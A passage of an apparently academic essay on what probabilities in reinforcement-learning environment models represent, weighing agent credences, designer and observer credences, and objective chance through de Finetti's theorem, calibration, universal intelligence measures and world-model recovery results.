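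De Finetti proved that if an agent's credences about an endless series have this symmetry, they exactly match those of an agent who believes in independent trials with an unknown θ and has a distribution over θ. So θ can be a device for organizing credences about moves that the agent can observe. The theorem doesn't show that θ is only such a device, but a defender of the credence view no longer has to admit that the agent believes in chances.

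### Uncertainty about the state

Another standard model, the partially observable Markov decision process, also makes credences part of what the agent plans with. But here the agent is unsure which state it is in, and the model takes the transition function as known. After action a and observation o, the agent's credence b(s) in each state changes to

b′(s′) ∝ Ω(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where Ω is the probability of the observation and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one.

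The player who doesn't know whether the machine is loose or tight is in this position. The machine's type is the hidden state, and the payout probabilities are given as 0.95 for a loose machine and 0.7 for a tight one. One payout raises the player's credence that the machine is loose from 0.8 to about 0.84, but the 0.95 stays the same however many payouts the player sees. In the Bayes-adaptive process, by contrast, every observed move changes a transition probability.

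Someone who thinks that all the probabilities are the agent's credences has to say that P is a credence the agent never revises, although it would be natural to read b as credence and P as chance. The difference between the two models depends partly on what we count as part of the state, because, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* notes, one can treat the unknown parameters θ as a hidden part of it. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes a model that includes both kinds of uncertainty, with separate Dirichlet counts for transitions and for observations.

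### What a wrong credence is wrong about

If there is no true value behind the 4/6, it is unclear what the agent could be wrong about. Savage's axioms don't settle this, since they require only that an agent's preferences be consistent. The statistician Joseph Kadane gives the example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are consistent, but most of us would expect them to be proved wrong within days.

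The agent can be wrong about what happens, which is an obvious objection to treating the probabilities as its own credences. In Jaynes's view, failed predictions are how we find out about factors we didn't know of. He said that rejecting a Bayesian calculation because its prediction failed is like disconnecting a fire alarm because the bell is annoying.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid describes a standard for credences. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days for which they put the probability of rain at 30%. The test compares forecasts with outcomes and doesn't require a "true" probability of rain on any particular day.

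Calibration over all forecasts together is a weak test. Suppose a lever alternates between coins and blanks. An agent that counts coins and ignores their order will soon forecast a coin with probability of about 0.5 on every pull, and half the pulls will produce one. But Dawid also lets a critic select pulls by any rule that uses only information available before each pull. If the critic selects the pulls that come straight after a coin, the agent still forecasts about 0.5, but none of those pulls produces a coin. The agent has missed a pattern in the world, and we can say so without assigning a chance to any pull. An agent that kept separate counts for when the tray holds a coin and when it is empty would quickly find the pattern.

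Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose credences obey the laws of probability, is certain of passing any such test in the long run. He found this troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and one who noticed and corrected this would depart from their own earlier credences, which coherence forbids. Dawid doubted that any coherent prior could allow for its own miscalibration, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. Kadane replied that no finite run of outcomes settles what happens in the limit, and that a complete prior already specifies how to respond to any data. This holds for an ideal forecaster, but as Kadane himself stressed, no one can write down a complete prior. A designer who saw the alternating coins would rightly change the model.

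Dawid's later result is more encouraging. If two computable models both pass every test of this kind that a computer could run on a given series of outcomes, their forecasts for that series must eventually agree. Good forecasters can therefore converge even if there are no objective chances. What they converge on depends on the information available to them, so a forecaster who can measure the speed of the lever's wheel may converge on different numbers from one who sees only coins. The full set of tests is also very demanding. A forecast of 0.9 for the simulated lever would fail, because some program contains the code and the seed and could select exactly the pulls that pay.

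Calibration tests a whole system of forecasts, and Dawid accepts that no outcome can refute a single probability such as 4/6. One of the two weather forecasters who gave rain tomorrow probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 may do better over many days. De Finetti himself held that some forecasters are better than others, as Dawid recalls in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*. But on the credence view, no fact about tomorrow makes 0.9 correct. A believer in propensities can say that such a fact exists, although Dawid points out that nobody can conceive of an instrument to measure it.

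### Agents that store no beliefs

Many learning agents have no environment model. Q-learning, a "model-free" method, keeps one number for each state and action, an estimate of the reward to come, and adjusts it a little after each step. If a coin is worth one unit and only the next reward counts, the number for the lever will settle near 0.9. This need not be a credence of 0.9 in getting a coin, because the number would be the same if the lever paid a coin worth two units 45% of the time, and the agent stores nothing that would distinguish the two cases.

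A defender of this view can reply that credences don't have to be stored anywhere. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains that in Savage's theory, a rational agent only has to act as if it maximized expected utility, and it needn't even have the concept of expected utility. If a Q-learning agent's preferences met Savage's axioms, his theorem would give it a unique probability function.

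Few such agents probably have the preferences that the theorem needs. Savage requires a ranking of all acts, including ones that no policy could carry out, such as an act whose prize depends on what would have happened after an action the agent didn't take. An agent in a casino chooses only between the levers in front of it, and many different credences might fit those choices.

The view also has a problem when the preferences are complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report the objection that the derived probability need not match the agent's actual beliefs, and that a different formula might fit the agent's psychology better. Savage's probability is unique only if we describe the agent as maximizing expected utility. The notes reply that this description is still the best explanation of the preferences. That is plausible for a person, who has beliefs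 we can ask about, and for a Bayes-adaptive agent, whose counts we can read. A Q-learning agent has nothing inside it that we can check the description against, so its credences depend on whether we choose to describe it that way.

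## The view that they are a designer's or observer's credences

A Q-learning agent may have no credences, but its designer presumably expected it to do well. Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford University and several co-authors treat the probabilities in an environment model as the designer's credences.

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) starts from a function ρ(o | h, a), the probability of observation o after history h and action a. The designer doesn't know ρ, so the paper treats it as a random variable, which means that the designer assigns prior probabilities to the functions it might be. If the designer knows only that the agent will play one of K arcade games, the prior covers K possibilities, even if nobody picked the game at random.

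They call the designer's uncertainty about ρ epistemic. Some things would be unpredictable even if the designer knew ρ, such as the shape of the next piece in Tetris, and they call this uncertainty aleatoric. They compare aleatoric uncertainty to roulette, where experiments can determine the probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty to a horse race, where the probabilities reflect beliefs. So in this version, the designer has credences about something that looks much like chance.

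Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph that Van Roy co-wrote, go further. They "take event probabilities to represent uncertainty from the agent designer's perspective", so ρ(o | h, a) is now the designer's own assessment of how likely o is. A designer who is unsure which of several functions ρ_θ is right averages them:

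ρ(o | h, a) = E[ρ_θ(o | h, a) | h, a],

using their credences about θ given the history, as the player did with the loose and tight machines. The monograph's own example has two coins of unknown bias. In the notation used here, the ρ of 2021 is the unknown true environment μ, and the ρ of 2023 is a mixture ξ with the designer's weights.

Kumar and colleagues treat the agent's actions in the same way. For them, π(a | h) is the designer's assessment of how likely the agent is to take action a, assuming that it follows policy π. This makes most sense for agents that draw random numbers to decide when to explore. A designer who knows the policy but not the draws will give the action probability π(a | h), whereas one who also knew the draws could be certain of it. (Whether an agent can have credences about its own actions is a separate problem.)

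### Why a designer would want this

Designers have to compare policies before they build the agents. In the design problem that Kumar and colleagues pose, the designer looks for the policy with the highest expected long-run average reward, subject to a limit on computation at each step. Calculating this expectation requires probabilities for the histories that each policy would lead to. If those probabilities had to be the agent's credences, each policy would be evaluated with different probabilities, and the designer couldn't compare the results. For example, an agent that was certain that every lever always gives a reward would score higher than a realistic one.

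The designer's reading also works for agents that have no beliefs. The monograph's running example is a neural network that predicts the next day's electricity price and adjusts its weights after each observation. The network and its training procedure define a policy, but neither has to contain a probability distribution over environments. Lu and colleagues allow an agent's stored knowledge to be any object of limited size that the agent can update step by step. In DQN, this knowledge consists of the network's weights and a buffer of recent experience.

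In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) study an even simpler case, a Q-learning agent that also counts how often it has tried each action in each state. The agent uses these counts to decide how optimistic to be. Unlike a Bayes-adaptive agent's counts, they don't record which state came next.

A designer's credences can be as much of an idealization as an agent's. Kumar and colleagues accept that in real applications a designer typically can't write ρ down, and that ρ is explicit mainly in theory and simulations. An engineer who tries three networks and keeps the best one hasn't consulted any ρ. Many agents also have a team of designers, who may disagree, and this view includes no rule for choosing whose credences to use.

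### When the designer knows the seed

Suppose the programmer sets a simulated lever to give a reward half the time. After many pulls, the agent has a credence of 1/2 that the next pull will be rewarded. The programmer chose the seed and has printed out the whole sequence, so their credence is either 0 or 1. Both have seen the same history and obey the laws of probability, and neither has made a mistake. They differ only in their background information, which Jaynes wanted every formula to include as the term I.

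The seed also affects which uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Lu and colleagues classify uncertainty about the next Tetris piece as aleatoric, but in an ordinary computer version the piece depends on a seed, as sticky actions do. If the description of the environment includes that seed, a designer who doesn't know it has only epistemic uncertainty about the pieces.

Now suppose that each pull costs 0.4 coins and the agent may decline. The agent values the next pull at 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 coins. The programmer sees that a blank is coming and values the same pull at −0.4 coins. Both numbers are expected rewards for that pull, so we have to ask which one to use.

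The agent has to choose with its own number, like the player who didn't know that the machine was loose, so it should pull.

A programmer choosing a design should use their own credences about the places where the agent will run. If five of the next ten pulls will pay, an agent that always pulls would earn 5 − 4 = 1 coin, and an agent that stores the printed list and pulls only when a coin is coming would earn 5 − 2 = 3. The list is the better design if the agent will run only with this seed. But if it will run with seeds the programmer doesn't know, they should not choose a design based on what they know about the test simulator. Their credence in each coin is then also 1/2, so over ten chances to pull, always pulling is worth 1 coin and the list, which pulls five times at arbitrary moments, is worth 0.5.

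How we should score an agent depends on what the score is for. To judge whether the agent chose sensibly, we should use its own credence, by which it was right to pull even though it lost 0.4 coins. If we want to know how well it does in a given environment, its beliefs don't matter. Dong and colleagues distinguish regret in a particular environment from expected regret, which averages over the designer's uncertainty. They call low expected regret a reasonable goal for a designer but prove their bounds for regret in each environment, so the bounds hold whatever the designer believes.

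Their simulation of a service station shows how a designer's assumption can mislead. Each customer pays $1 on arrival, and fast service costs $0.50 per time step while slow service is free. Customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had a long wait. One agent estimates the arrival rate and assumes it will stay fixed. Under that assumption slow service is best, so the agent never switches to fast service. In fact, the best policy is to serve everyone fast, which earns $0.50 per step. A Q-learning agent, designed without the assumption, eventually learns that its choices affect arrivals and does better.

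### The evaluator's weights

Scoring an agent across many environments requires a weight for each. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define the intelligence of an agent with policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward can't exceed one. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

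The probabilities within V are those of μ, as if μ were the true environment. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) are prior probabilities for environments, and Legg and Hutter introduce them from the agent's point of view. When many hypotheses fit an agent's observations, it should prefer the simplest, by Occam's razor. For example, most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

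But the agents being scored need not have this prior, or any other. One example is an agent that acts at random, which scores low because it fails to exploit even simple regularities. Another is the chess computer Deep Blue, which does extremely well at chess and badly at nearly everything else. Because chess has a small weight, Deep Blue ranks below a simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The weights therefore belong to the evaluator, who uses them to decide how much each environment should count.

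Legg and Hutter give an example in which a sensible choice turns out badly. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". Players who answer yes get the note. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will be answering yes every time, but on that round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, given what the player knows.

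Yet V counts only reward, so in this environment the dim player could get the higher value. The sensible player can score higher only in the weighted sum. The same game without a gun presumably has a shorter description than the game with a gun in round thirteen, so it gets more weight.

Other evaluators may prefer different weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the definition. Someone buying a chess computer could reasonably give nearly all the weight to chess and rank Deep Blue first, although nothing about the agents has changed. Evaluators who accept the razor still have to choose a machine on which to measure program length, and the scores depend on that choice.

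### What an observer can learn from behaviour

An observer who neither designed a system nor wants to score it may still want to know what it believes, and may not even be sure that it is an agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a device that maps inputs to outputs with describing it as an agent that pursues a goal. The observer gives each kind of description a prior probability of 1/2 and updates by Bayes' theorem. If the agent descriptions together make the observed behaviour three times as probable as the device descriptions do, the observer's probability that the system is an agent rises to 3/4. This probability is the observer's credence, and an observer with a different prior could reach a different one from the same behaviour.

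Even if the observer is satisfied that the system is an agent, its beliefs are hard to separate from its desires. A player who walks past a lever may think that it seldom pays, or may not want coins. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), inferring rewards has the same problem, because many combinations of a reward and a way of acting fit the same behaviour, and preferring simple combinations isn't enough to find the right one. The observer can make progress if the rewards are known.

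Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use known rewards to estimate what people believe about the effects of their actions. They assume that a person's actions are nearly optimal under the person's own model, and look for the transition function that makes the recorded actions most probable. Using a single task can produce a badly wrong estimate, because a model in which every action leads straight to the target may explain the actions well. So they use several tasks, or restrict the search to models that resemble the real dynamics. They also tested the method on 12 people playing the game Lunar Lander. The recovered model explained the players' actions better than the game's real dynamics did, which suggests that the players had mistaken beliefs about the controls.

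*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar work on professional tennis servers. An observer can reasonably assume that the servers want to win, and then infer how they believe the direction of a serve affects the next point. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies the idea to foraging. Its method could test, for example, whether an animal superstitiously believes that two independent food sources are connected.

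All of these methods recover credences, because they assume that the agent acts sensibly by its own model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume instead that the agent succeeds. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities stay fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

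Their procedure gives the agent a series of either-or goals and records its first action for each. Suppose there are two levers, and the left one pays a coin with probability 0.9. The agent succeeds if it either starts with the left lever and then gets at most k coins from 100 further pulls of that lever, or starts with the right lever and then gets more than k coins from 100 pulls of the left one. A perfect agent will start with the right lever when k is below 90 and with the left lever when k is 90 or more. The observer can infer from this switching point that the transition probability is about 0.9.

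Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover every transition probability P in this way, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.9 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.04 for a perfect agent and 0.06 for one guaranteed only half the best possible probability of success. For rare transitions, the error can be large compared with P, so an imperfect agent need not have learned their probabilities. The result also requires goals with several steps. If an agent is optimal only for goals that its first action must achieve immediately, its policy doesn't narrow down the probabilities at all.

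Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem guaranteed nothing about the trained agents, because they failed completely at some goals. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues stress that the procedure recovers the world's dynamics, because success depends on the true probabilities. They contrast this with Savage's theorem, which might assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that has learned nothing and picks actions at random. They also say that the result doesn't show how the agent uses the information or, in any deeper sense, what it knows.

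But they add that a small change in the assumptions gives the agent's beliefs instead. If the agent nearly maximizes its probability of success according to its own model, right or wrong, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. An agent that wrongly believes the left lever pays with probability 0.7 will switch at around 70 coins. Asked to choose between at most 75 coins and more than 75, it will choose at most 75 and almost certainly fail. It therefore violates the original assumption but meets the new one, so 0.7 is its credence rather than the chance of a coin. The observer gets the number from the agent's actions but needs a further assumption to say what it represents.

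Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that can't see the whole state. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying dynamics, and the observer may not be able to recover them.

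Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment. They distinguish the agent's model from the true one and link the two with an assumption they call grounding, which is that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment. The observer can then infer those beliefs from the training data. But the agent's behaviour in a new environment may depend on beliefs about things the data don't cover.

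In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. The system has learned exactly how each treatment works on the training patients. Its developers want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on all the training data. Under one, the first treatment helps 20% of the new patients and the second helps 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The system could have either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

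An observer can still rule out some decisions from the system's past behaviour. This is more likely when the new conditions were common in training, because the observer then has more data on what the system expects under them. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no record of its past behaviour can rule out either treatment.

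## When chance and ignorance give the same predictions

Two players expect the same lever to pay with probability 0.9. One thinks nothing settles the result until the pull, and the other thinks a list inside the machine settles every result in advance. If the second player spreads their credence over the possible lists in the right way, the two views give the same probability to every record of coins and blanks, so no run of pulls, however long, can show who is right.

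### Averaging over deterministic worlds

Hutter's theorem about deterministic functions and step-by-step probabilities rests on a simple sum. The matching stochastic environment gives a series of percepts the total weight of all the functions q that would produce it:

μ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) = Σ μ(q), summed over every q for which q(a₁…aₖ) = e₁…eₖ.

An agent pulls one of two levers once and gets either a coin or a blank. Four deterministic functions from lever to outcome are possible, and the last three columns show three ways of weighting them.

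| Left lever | Right lever | Even weights | Levers always match | Levers never match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin | coin | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| blank | blank | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| coin | blank | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| blank | coin | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each weighting gives a total weight of 1/2 to the functions in which the left lever pays, and 1/2 to those in which the right lever pays. Three players with these beliefs would accept the same bets on either lever. They disagree only about whether the unpulled lever would have paid. If the left lever has paid, the probability that the right one would have paid too is 1/2 for the first player, 1 for the second and 0 for the third. Infinitely many other weightings also give 1/2 for both levers.

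Further pulls, such as trying the right lever next, cannot separate beliefs covered by the theorem, because those beliefs agree on every series of percepts for every series of actions. With a second pull, each function has to cover both pulls, which raises the number of functions from 4 to 64. If the players think that the same row of the table governs both pulls, they give different probabilities to a coin on the left followed by a coin on the right. Their beliefs then no longer match the same stochastic environment, so the theorem does not cover them.

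A casino could make the disagreement observable by displaying what the other lever would have paid. The percept would then contain both results, and the players would assign probabilities of 1/2, 1 and 0 to the two results matching. So whether two views lead to the same predictions depends on what the agent can perceive.

The theorem also covers decisions, although the two agents calculate differently. The first works out each policy's total reward under every deterministic function and takes the weighted average. After each percept, it discards the functions that don't fit the history and rescales the other weights. The second agent works backwards from its last step, using the probability of each next percept. They agree because that probability equals the share of the remaining weight on functions that produce that percept. For a lever with a 0.9 chance of paying a coin on each pull, the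 functions that give a coin on the first pull have a total weight of 0.9, and those that give coins on the first two pulls have 0.81. After one coin, 0.9 of the remaining weight is therefore on functions that give a second. Hutter assumes finitely many actions and percepts and a finite lifetime.

The predictions match exactly only if there are enough functions. The simulated lever has too few because its seed is only 32 bits long, and 33 pulls have twice as many possible records as there are seeds. Some records that are possible under a 0.9 chance therefore cannot occur, so predictions based on ignorance of the seed approximate those based on chance only for a limited number of pulls.

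One can also turn a stochastic environment into a deterministic one. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, add an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 to the starting state of a decision process. Each step uses up one number, and a fixed function determines the next state from the current state, the action and that number, so all the randomness is in the starting state. The agent sees the original state but not the random numbers, and every policy has the same expected reward as before. The simulated lever works in much the same way, except that its numbers come from a seed.

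Many different functions fit the same process, and Ng and Jordan warn that the choice of function can affect their algorithm, which draws a limited number of these lists and tests every policy on the same ones. Suppose two levers each pay half the time. If both pay when the number is at most 1/2, they do equally well on every list, and the algorithm correctly rates them as equal. If the right lever instead pays when the number is above 1/2, exactly one lever pays on each list, and with 100 lists their estimated values will typically differ by about 0.1 coins. The last two columns of the table show these two cases. A policy's expected reward does not depend on what would have happened under the other action, but the accuracy of a designer's estimate of that reward from a sample can.

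The equivalence matters for agents whose hypotheses are all deterministic. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) explain that the universal prior's mixture over deterministic programs is also a weighted average over a much larger class of environments, many of them stochastic. They make this point after acknowledging that it seems restrictive to believe that a computer program generates everything one perceives. An agent acts the same way under either description of the prior, so having only deterministic hypotheses doesn't imply that it will handle a stochastic world badly.

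### One prediction rule, several mechanisms

Different mixtures of chance and ignorance can also give the same predictions. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a designer doesn't know the bias p of a coin, its chance of landing heads, and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of heads on the first toss is the average of p, which is 1/2. The probability of two heads is the average of p²:

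∫₀¹ p² dp = 1/3.

After one head, the probability of another is therefore (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. Someone who knows that the coin is fair also gives the first head a probability of 1/2, but still gives the second 1/2 after seeing the first, so two heads have a probability of only 1/4. Ten heads in a row have probability 1/11 for the designer and 1/1024 for the person who knows the coin is fair. Not knowing a chance is different from knowing that it is 1/2, and a few tosses can provide strong evidence about which person has the better model.

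But the designer could make the same predictions without assuming that the coin has a bias. The counting rule, with a prior count of 1 for each side, gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. Kumar and colleagues point out that observations from an environment with an unknown parameter are "indistinguishable" from observations generated by the single averaged function. They define an environment by that function because it is unique, whereas it can be split into a prior and a set of chances in many ways.

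The same predictions can be split between chance and ignorance in very different ways, as an urn shows. The urn starts with one white and one black ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The probability of white is 1/2 at first and 2/3 after one white ball, and it follows the same rule as the probability of heads for the coin. If the draws are chancy, a spectator who knows what the urn contains knows the chance of white at each draw, and that chance changes from draw to draw. The coin's chance of heads is fixed, but the spectator doesn't know it. A third possibility is a list of outcomes fixed in advance, with credence 1/3 that it begins with two heads, 1/3 that it begins with two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed order, and so on for longer lists. Every chance is then zero or one.

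No record of heads and tails, however long, can favour one of these mechanisms over the others. Looking into the urn would distinguish them, because its contents are a further percept and the three views give different predictions for it.

### What de Finetti's theorem gives the subjectivist

If the split isn't unique, we might wonder why people so often describe their predictions in terms of an unknown chance. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that they can whenever their credences about an endless series are exchangeable, that is, don't depend on order. In symbols, any particular series with k coins in n pulls then has the probability

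∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ),

where F is the prior over the unknown chance θ. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* stresses the order of the argument: the 2024 review starts with credences about observable events, and the random parameter comes out as an implication. In the stronger words of *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025), coherent exchangeable prediction is equivalent to "Bayesian updating on an unknown law".

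*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) adds that the distribution F is unique. This is consistent with the urn and the fixed list, because it means only that there is one way to write the predictions as a mixture of independent trials with a constant probability. Other descriptions can give the same predictions. The urn's draws, for example, are not independent, yet they have the same F as the coin of unknown bias.

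Some simple learning rules fail this condition. Suppose an agent starts with a forecast of 0.5 for a coin and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result, as many reward-learning methods do with their estimates. It gives a blank followed by two coins a probability of about 0.1136, but two coins followed by a blank about 0.1114. The order matters because the rule gives recent results more weight, so no prior over a fixed chance would reproduce the agent's forecasts.

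The series also has to be endless, or the agent must at least be able to extend its credences to an endless series. Suppose we draw both balls from an urn with one white and one black ball. Each order has probability 1/2, so order doesn't matter. But we can't draw two balls of the same colour, whereas independent draws with a fixed chance of white always leave at least one of white-white and black-black possible.

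According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), the theorem gives the subjectivist an explanation of why frequencies converge and a reason to learn from experience, both of which seemed to need objective chances. An agent with exchangeable credences is certain that frequencies will converge. Under mild conditions, the agent's distribution over θ also concentrates around the observed frequency, and the paper presents this as a solution to Hume's problem of why the future should resemble the past.

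That seems too strong. The theorem shows what an agent with these credences must expect, but not that those expectations will be right. The agent that counted coins and ignored their order, for example, would never learn that its lever alternates. The mild conditions also matter, because a person who is certain that a coin is fair has exchangeable credences too, but never changes their forecast. De Finetti explains how someone can learn from frequencies without believing in chance, which is a real gain for the subjectivist, but he doesn't show that the world has the symmetry.

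### From coins to decision processes

Environment models usually have states, and order matters when the next state depends on the present one. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, therefore use a weaker symmetry called partial exchangeability, which requires two sequences to have the same probability if they start in the same state and contain the same number of each kind of transition.

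For the lever, the sequences "empty, empty, coin, empty" and "empty, coin, empty, empty" must be equally probable, because each contains one transition from empty to empty, one from empty to coin and one from coin to empty. But an agent may give "empty, coin, empty, coin" a higher probability than "empty, empty, coin, coin", because their transitions differ. This lets the agent learn the alternating pattern.

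Diaconis and Freedman prove that, for a recurrent process, meaning one that keeps returning to its starting state, credences have this symmetry exactly when they form a mixture of Markov chains. Without recurrence, the equivalence can fail. Suppose a lever is certain to pay exactly three coins and then jam for good. No other possible sequence has the same start and the same transition counts, so the symmetry holds trivially. But in a Markov chain that stays with coins with probability r, the chance of exactly three coins is r²(1 − r), which is never more than 4/27, or about 15%, so no mixture of such chains can make the three coins certain.

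Real agents also have finite lives. Zaman (1986) shows in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* that if a finite sequence has this symmetry and its probabilities don't change over time, any shorter run of consecutive states within it is nearly a mixture of Markov chains. So the subjectivist can often keep the unknown chain as an approximation.

An agent's actions add a complication, because the probability of a history depends on its policy as well as on the environment. Kumar and colleagues remove the policy by dividing by the probabilities of the actions:

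P_π(h) / [π(a₀ | h₀) × π(a₁ | h₁) × …].

Kumar and colleagues consider the probability of a history's states given its actions. They require this probability to be the same for any two histories of the same length that contain each combination of state, action and next state the same number of times, whatever policies produced them. They also assume that an agent that chooses every action with equal probability will keep returning to the first state it reaches. They prove that an environment meeting both conditions is a mixture of Markov decision processes, and that every such mixture meets the first condition. Their proof treats each pair of state and action as a single state and applies the theorem of Diaconis and Freedman.

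This lets the subjectivist make sense of how reinforcement learning researchers usually describe an agent, as learning an unknown transition function. If the designer's credences have the symmetry, they justify that description, whether or not the transition function is a feature of the world.

The theorem also shows when the description fails. In the earlier example, two doors lead to the merged state m, where "go" works only for an agent that came through the left door. An agent might go through the left door in one round and the right door in the next, returning to the doors after each attempt. Succeeding and then failing gives the same transition counts as failing and then succeeding, because the state is m either way. But given these actions, the first history is certain and the second is impossible. A designer who knows how the doors work therefore can't represent these predictions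 as uncertainty about a decision process with state m. So we can tell from the designer's credences, without any claim about chance, that m is not a proper state.

### How a believer in chance can reply

Because both descriptions give the same predictions, these theorems don't determine which one is true. If exchangeable credences are equivalent to uncertainty about a chance, a subjectivist may conclude that we don't need the chance, while a believer in chance may conclude that the subjectivist has been talking about chances all along.

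Someone who believes in objective chance can also ask why anyone should ignore the order of outcomes. With the lever, the obvious reason is that every pull has the same chance of paying and earlier pulls don't affect later ones. A mechanic who finds that the lever jams after three payouts will stop ignoring order, which suggests that ignoring it was a judgement about the machine from the start.

The subjectivist might answer that they have no reason to tell one pull from another, but that is not enough for them to learn from past pulls. If someone treats every sequence of coins and blanks as equally likely, order doesn't matter to them, yet after a hundred coins they still give a coin on the next pull a probability of 1/2. To learn, they must also think that past coins are evidence for future ones, and it is fair to ask why they think so.

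A better answer is that the pulls share some stable feature of the machine, such as the proportion of blank wedges on its wheel. That proportion is a physical fact rather than a chance, and uncertainty about it makes past results relevant to future ones. Someone who believes in chances can still ask why the wheel stops at each wedge about equally often, and the answer again depends on what we assume about the speeds of the spins. It is therefore reasonable to ask for an explanation, but the need for one doesn't by itself show that chances exist.

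### Can deterministic environments replace stochastic ones?

Even if chance and ignorance are interchangeable in this way, it may matter whether researchers study deterministic or stochastic environments. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) argue that the two kinds of theory may not be equivalent, which they write would be "scandalous".

They imagine that a laboratory has built agents for one framework and someone else wants to use those agents in the environments of another. A transformation converts each agent π into an agent π* that can run in the new environments, and matches each new environment μ with an old one, μ′. The main requirement is that, for any two agents π and ρ, π* gets less expected total reward than ρ* in μ exactly when π gets less than ρ in μ′. The transformation also mustn't convert every agent into the same agent,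 or match every new environment with the same old one.

This criterion is meant to preserve relative intelligence. Alexander and Pedersen compare two agents by an election in which each environment votes for the agent that gets more reward there, regardless of the margin. An ultrafilter determines which sets of environments form a majority. They prove that a transformation preserves the results of these elections. They don't use Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because they couldn't prove such results for it.

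Agents and environments can each be deterministic or stochastic, so there are four frameworks and twelve possible conversions between them. Alexander and Pedersen conclude that only five of the twelve exist and that no two frameworks convert into each other in both directions. Some of the five are easy because a deterministic environment is a stochastic one in which every probability is zero or one.

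The argument for the other seven assumes that rewards are whole numbers. If we mix two stochastic environments in different proportions, an agent's expected reward can take infinitely many values between two limits. A deterministic agent in a deterministic environment gets a whole-number total reward, and only finitely many whole numbers lie between any two limits. We therefore cannot match all the mixtures with deterministic environments and keep them in the same order.

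However, the proof about environments has a gap. It compares one agent across two environments, while the criterion only compares two agents in the same environment. When there are at least two actions, a crude conversion meets the criterion as defined. It replaces every deterministic agent with one of two fixed agents, A or B, depending on that agent's first move after a certain opening percept. It matches each stochastic environment with a deterministic game that opens with that percept and gives a reward of one for the move that corresponds to whichever of A and B does better in the stochastic environment. If they do equally well, the game gives no reward. To rule out this conversion, the criterion must also require comparisons across environments to be preserved. The parallel proof about mixtures of agents doesn't have this gap.

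Even under the stricter criterion, the result is consistent with Hutter's theorem, because a transformation has to match each stochastic environment with a single deterministic one, while Hutter matches it with a weighted collection. The average over all the lists can be exactly 0.9 of a coin on one pull, even though no single list pays that amount. Alexander and Pedersen's proof uses a similar lemma: for any weighted set of stochastic environments, there is one stochastic environment in which every agent's expected reward is the weighted average of its expected rewards in the set.

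The result is also limited to whole-number rewards. Alexander and Pedersen don't know whether it would hold if rewards could be fractions, and they call the paper an initial step. Their warning is most relevant to researchers who replace a stochastic environment with one deterministic copy, for example by testing every agent on the same seed, because an agent can then score well by memorizing that seed's results.

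## When the difference changes what the agent should do

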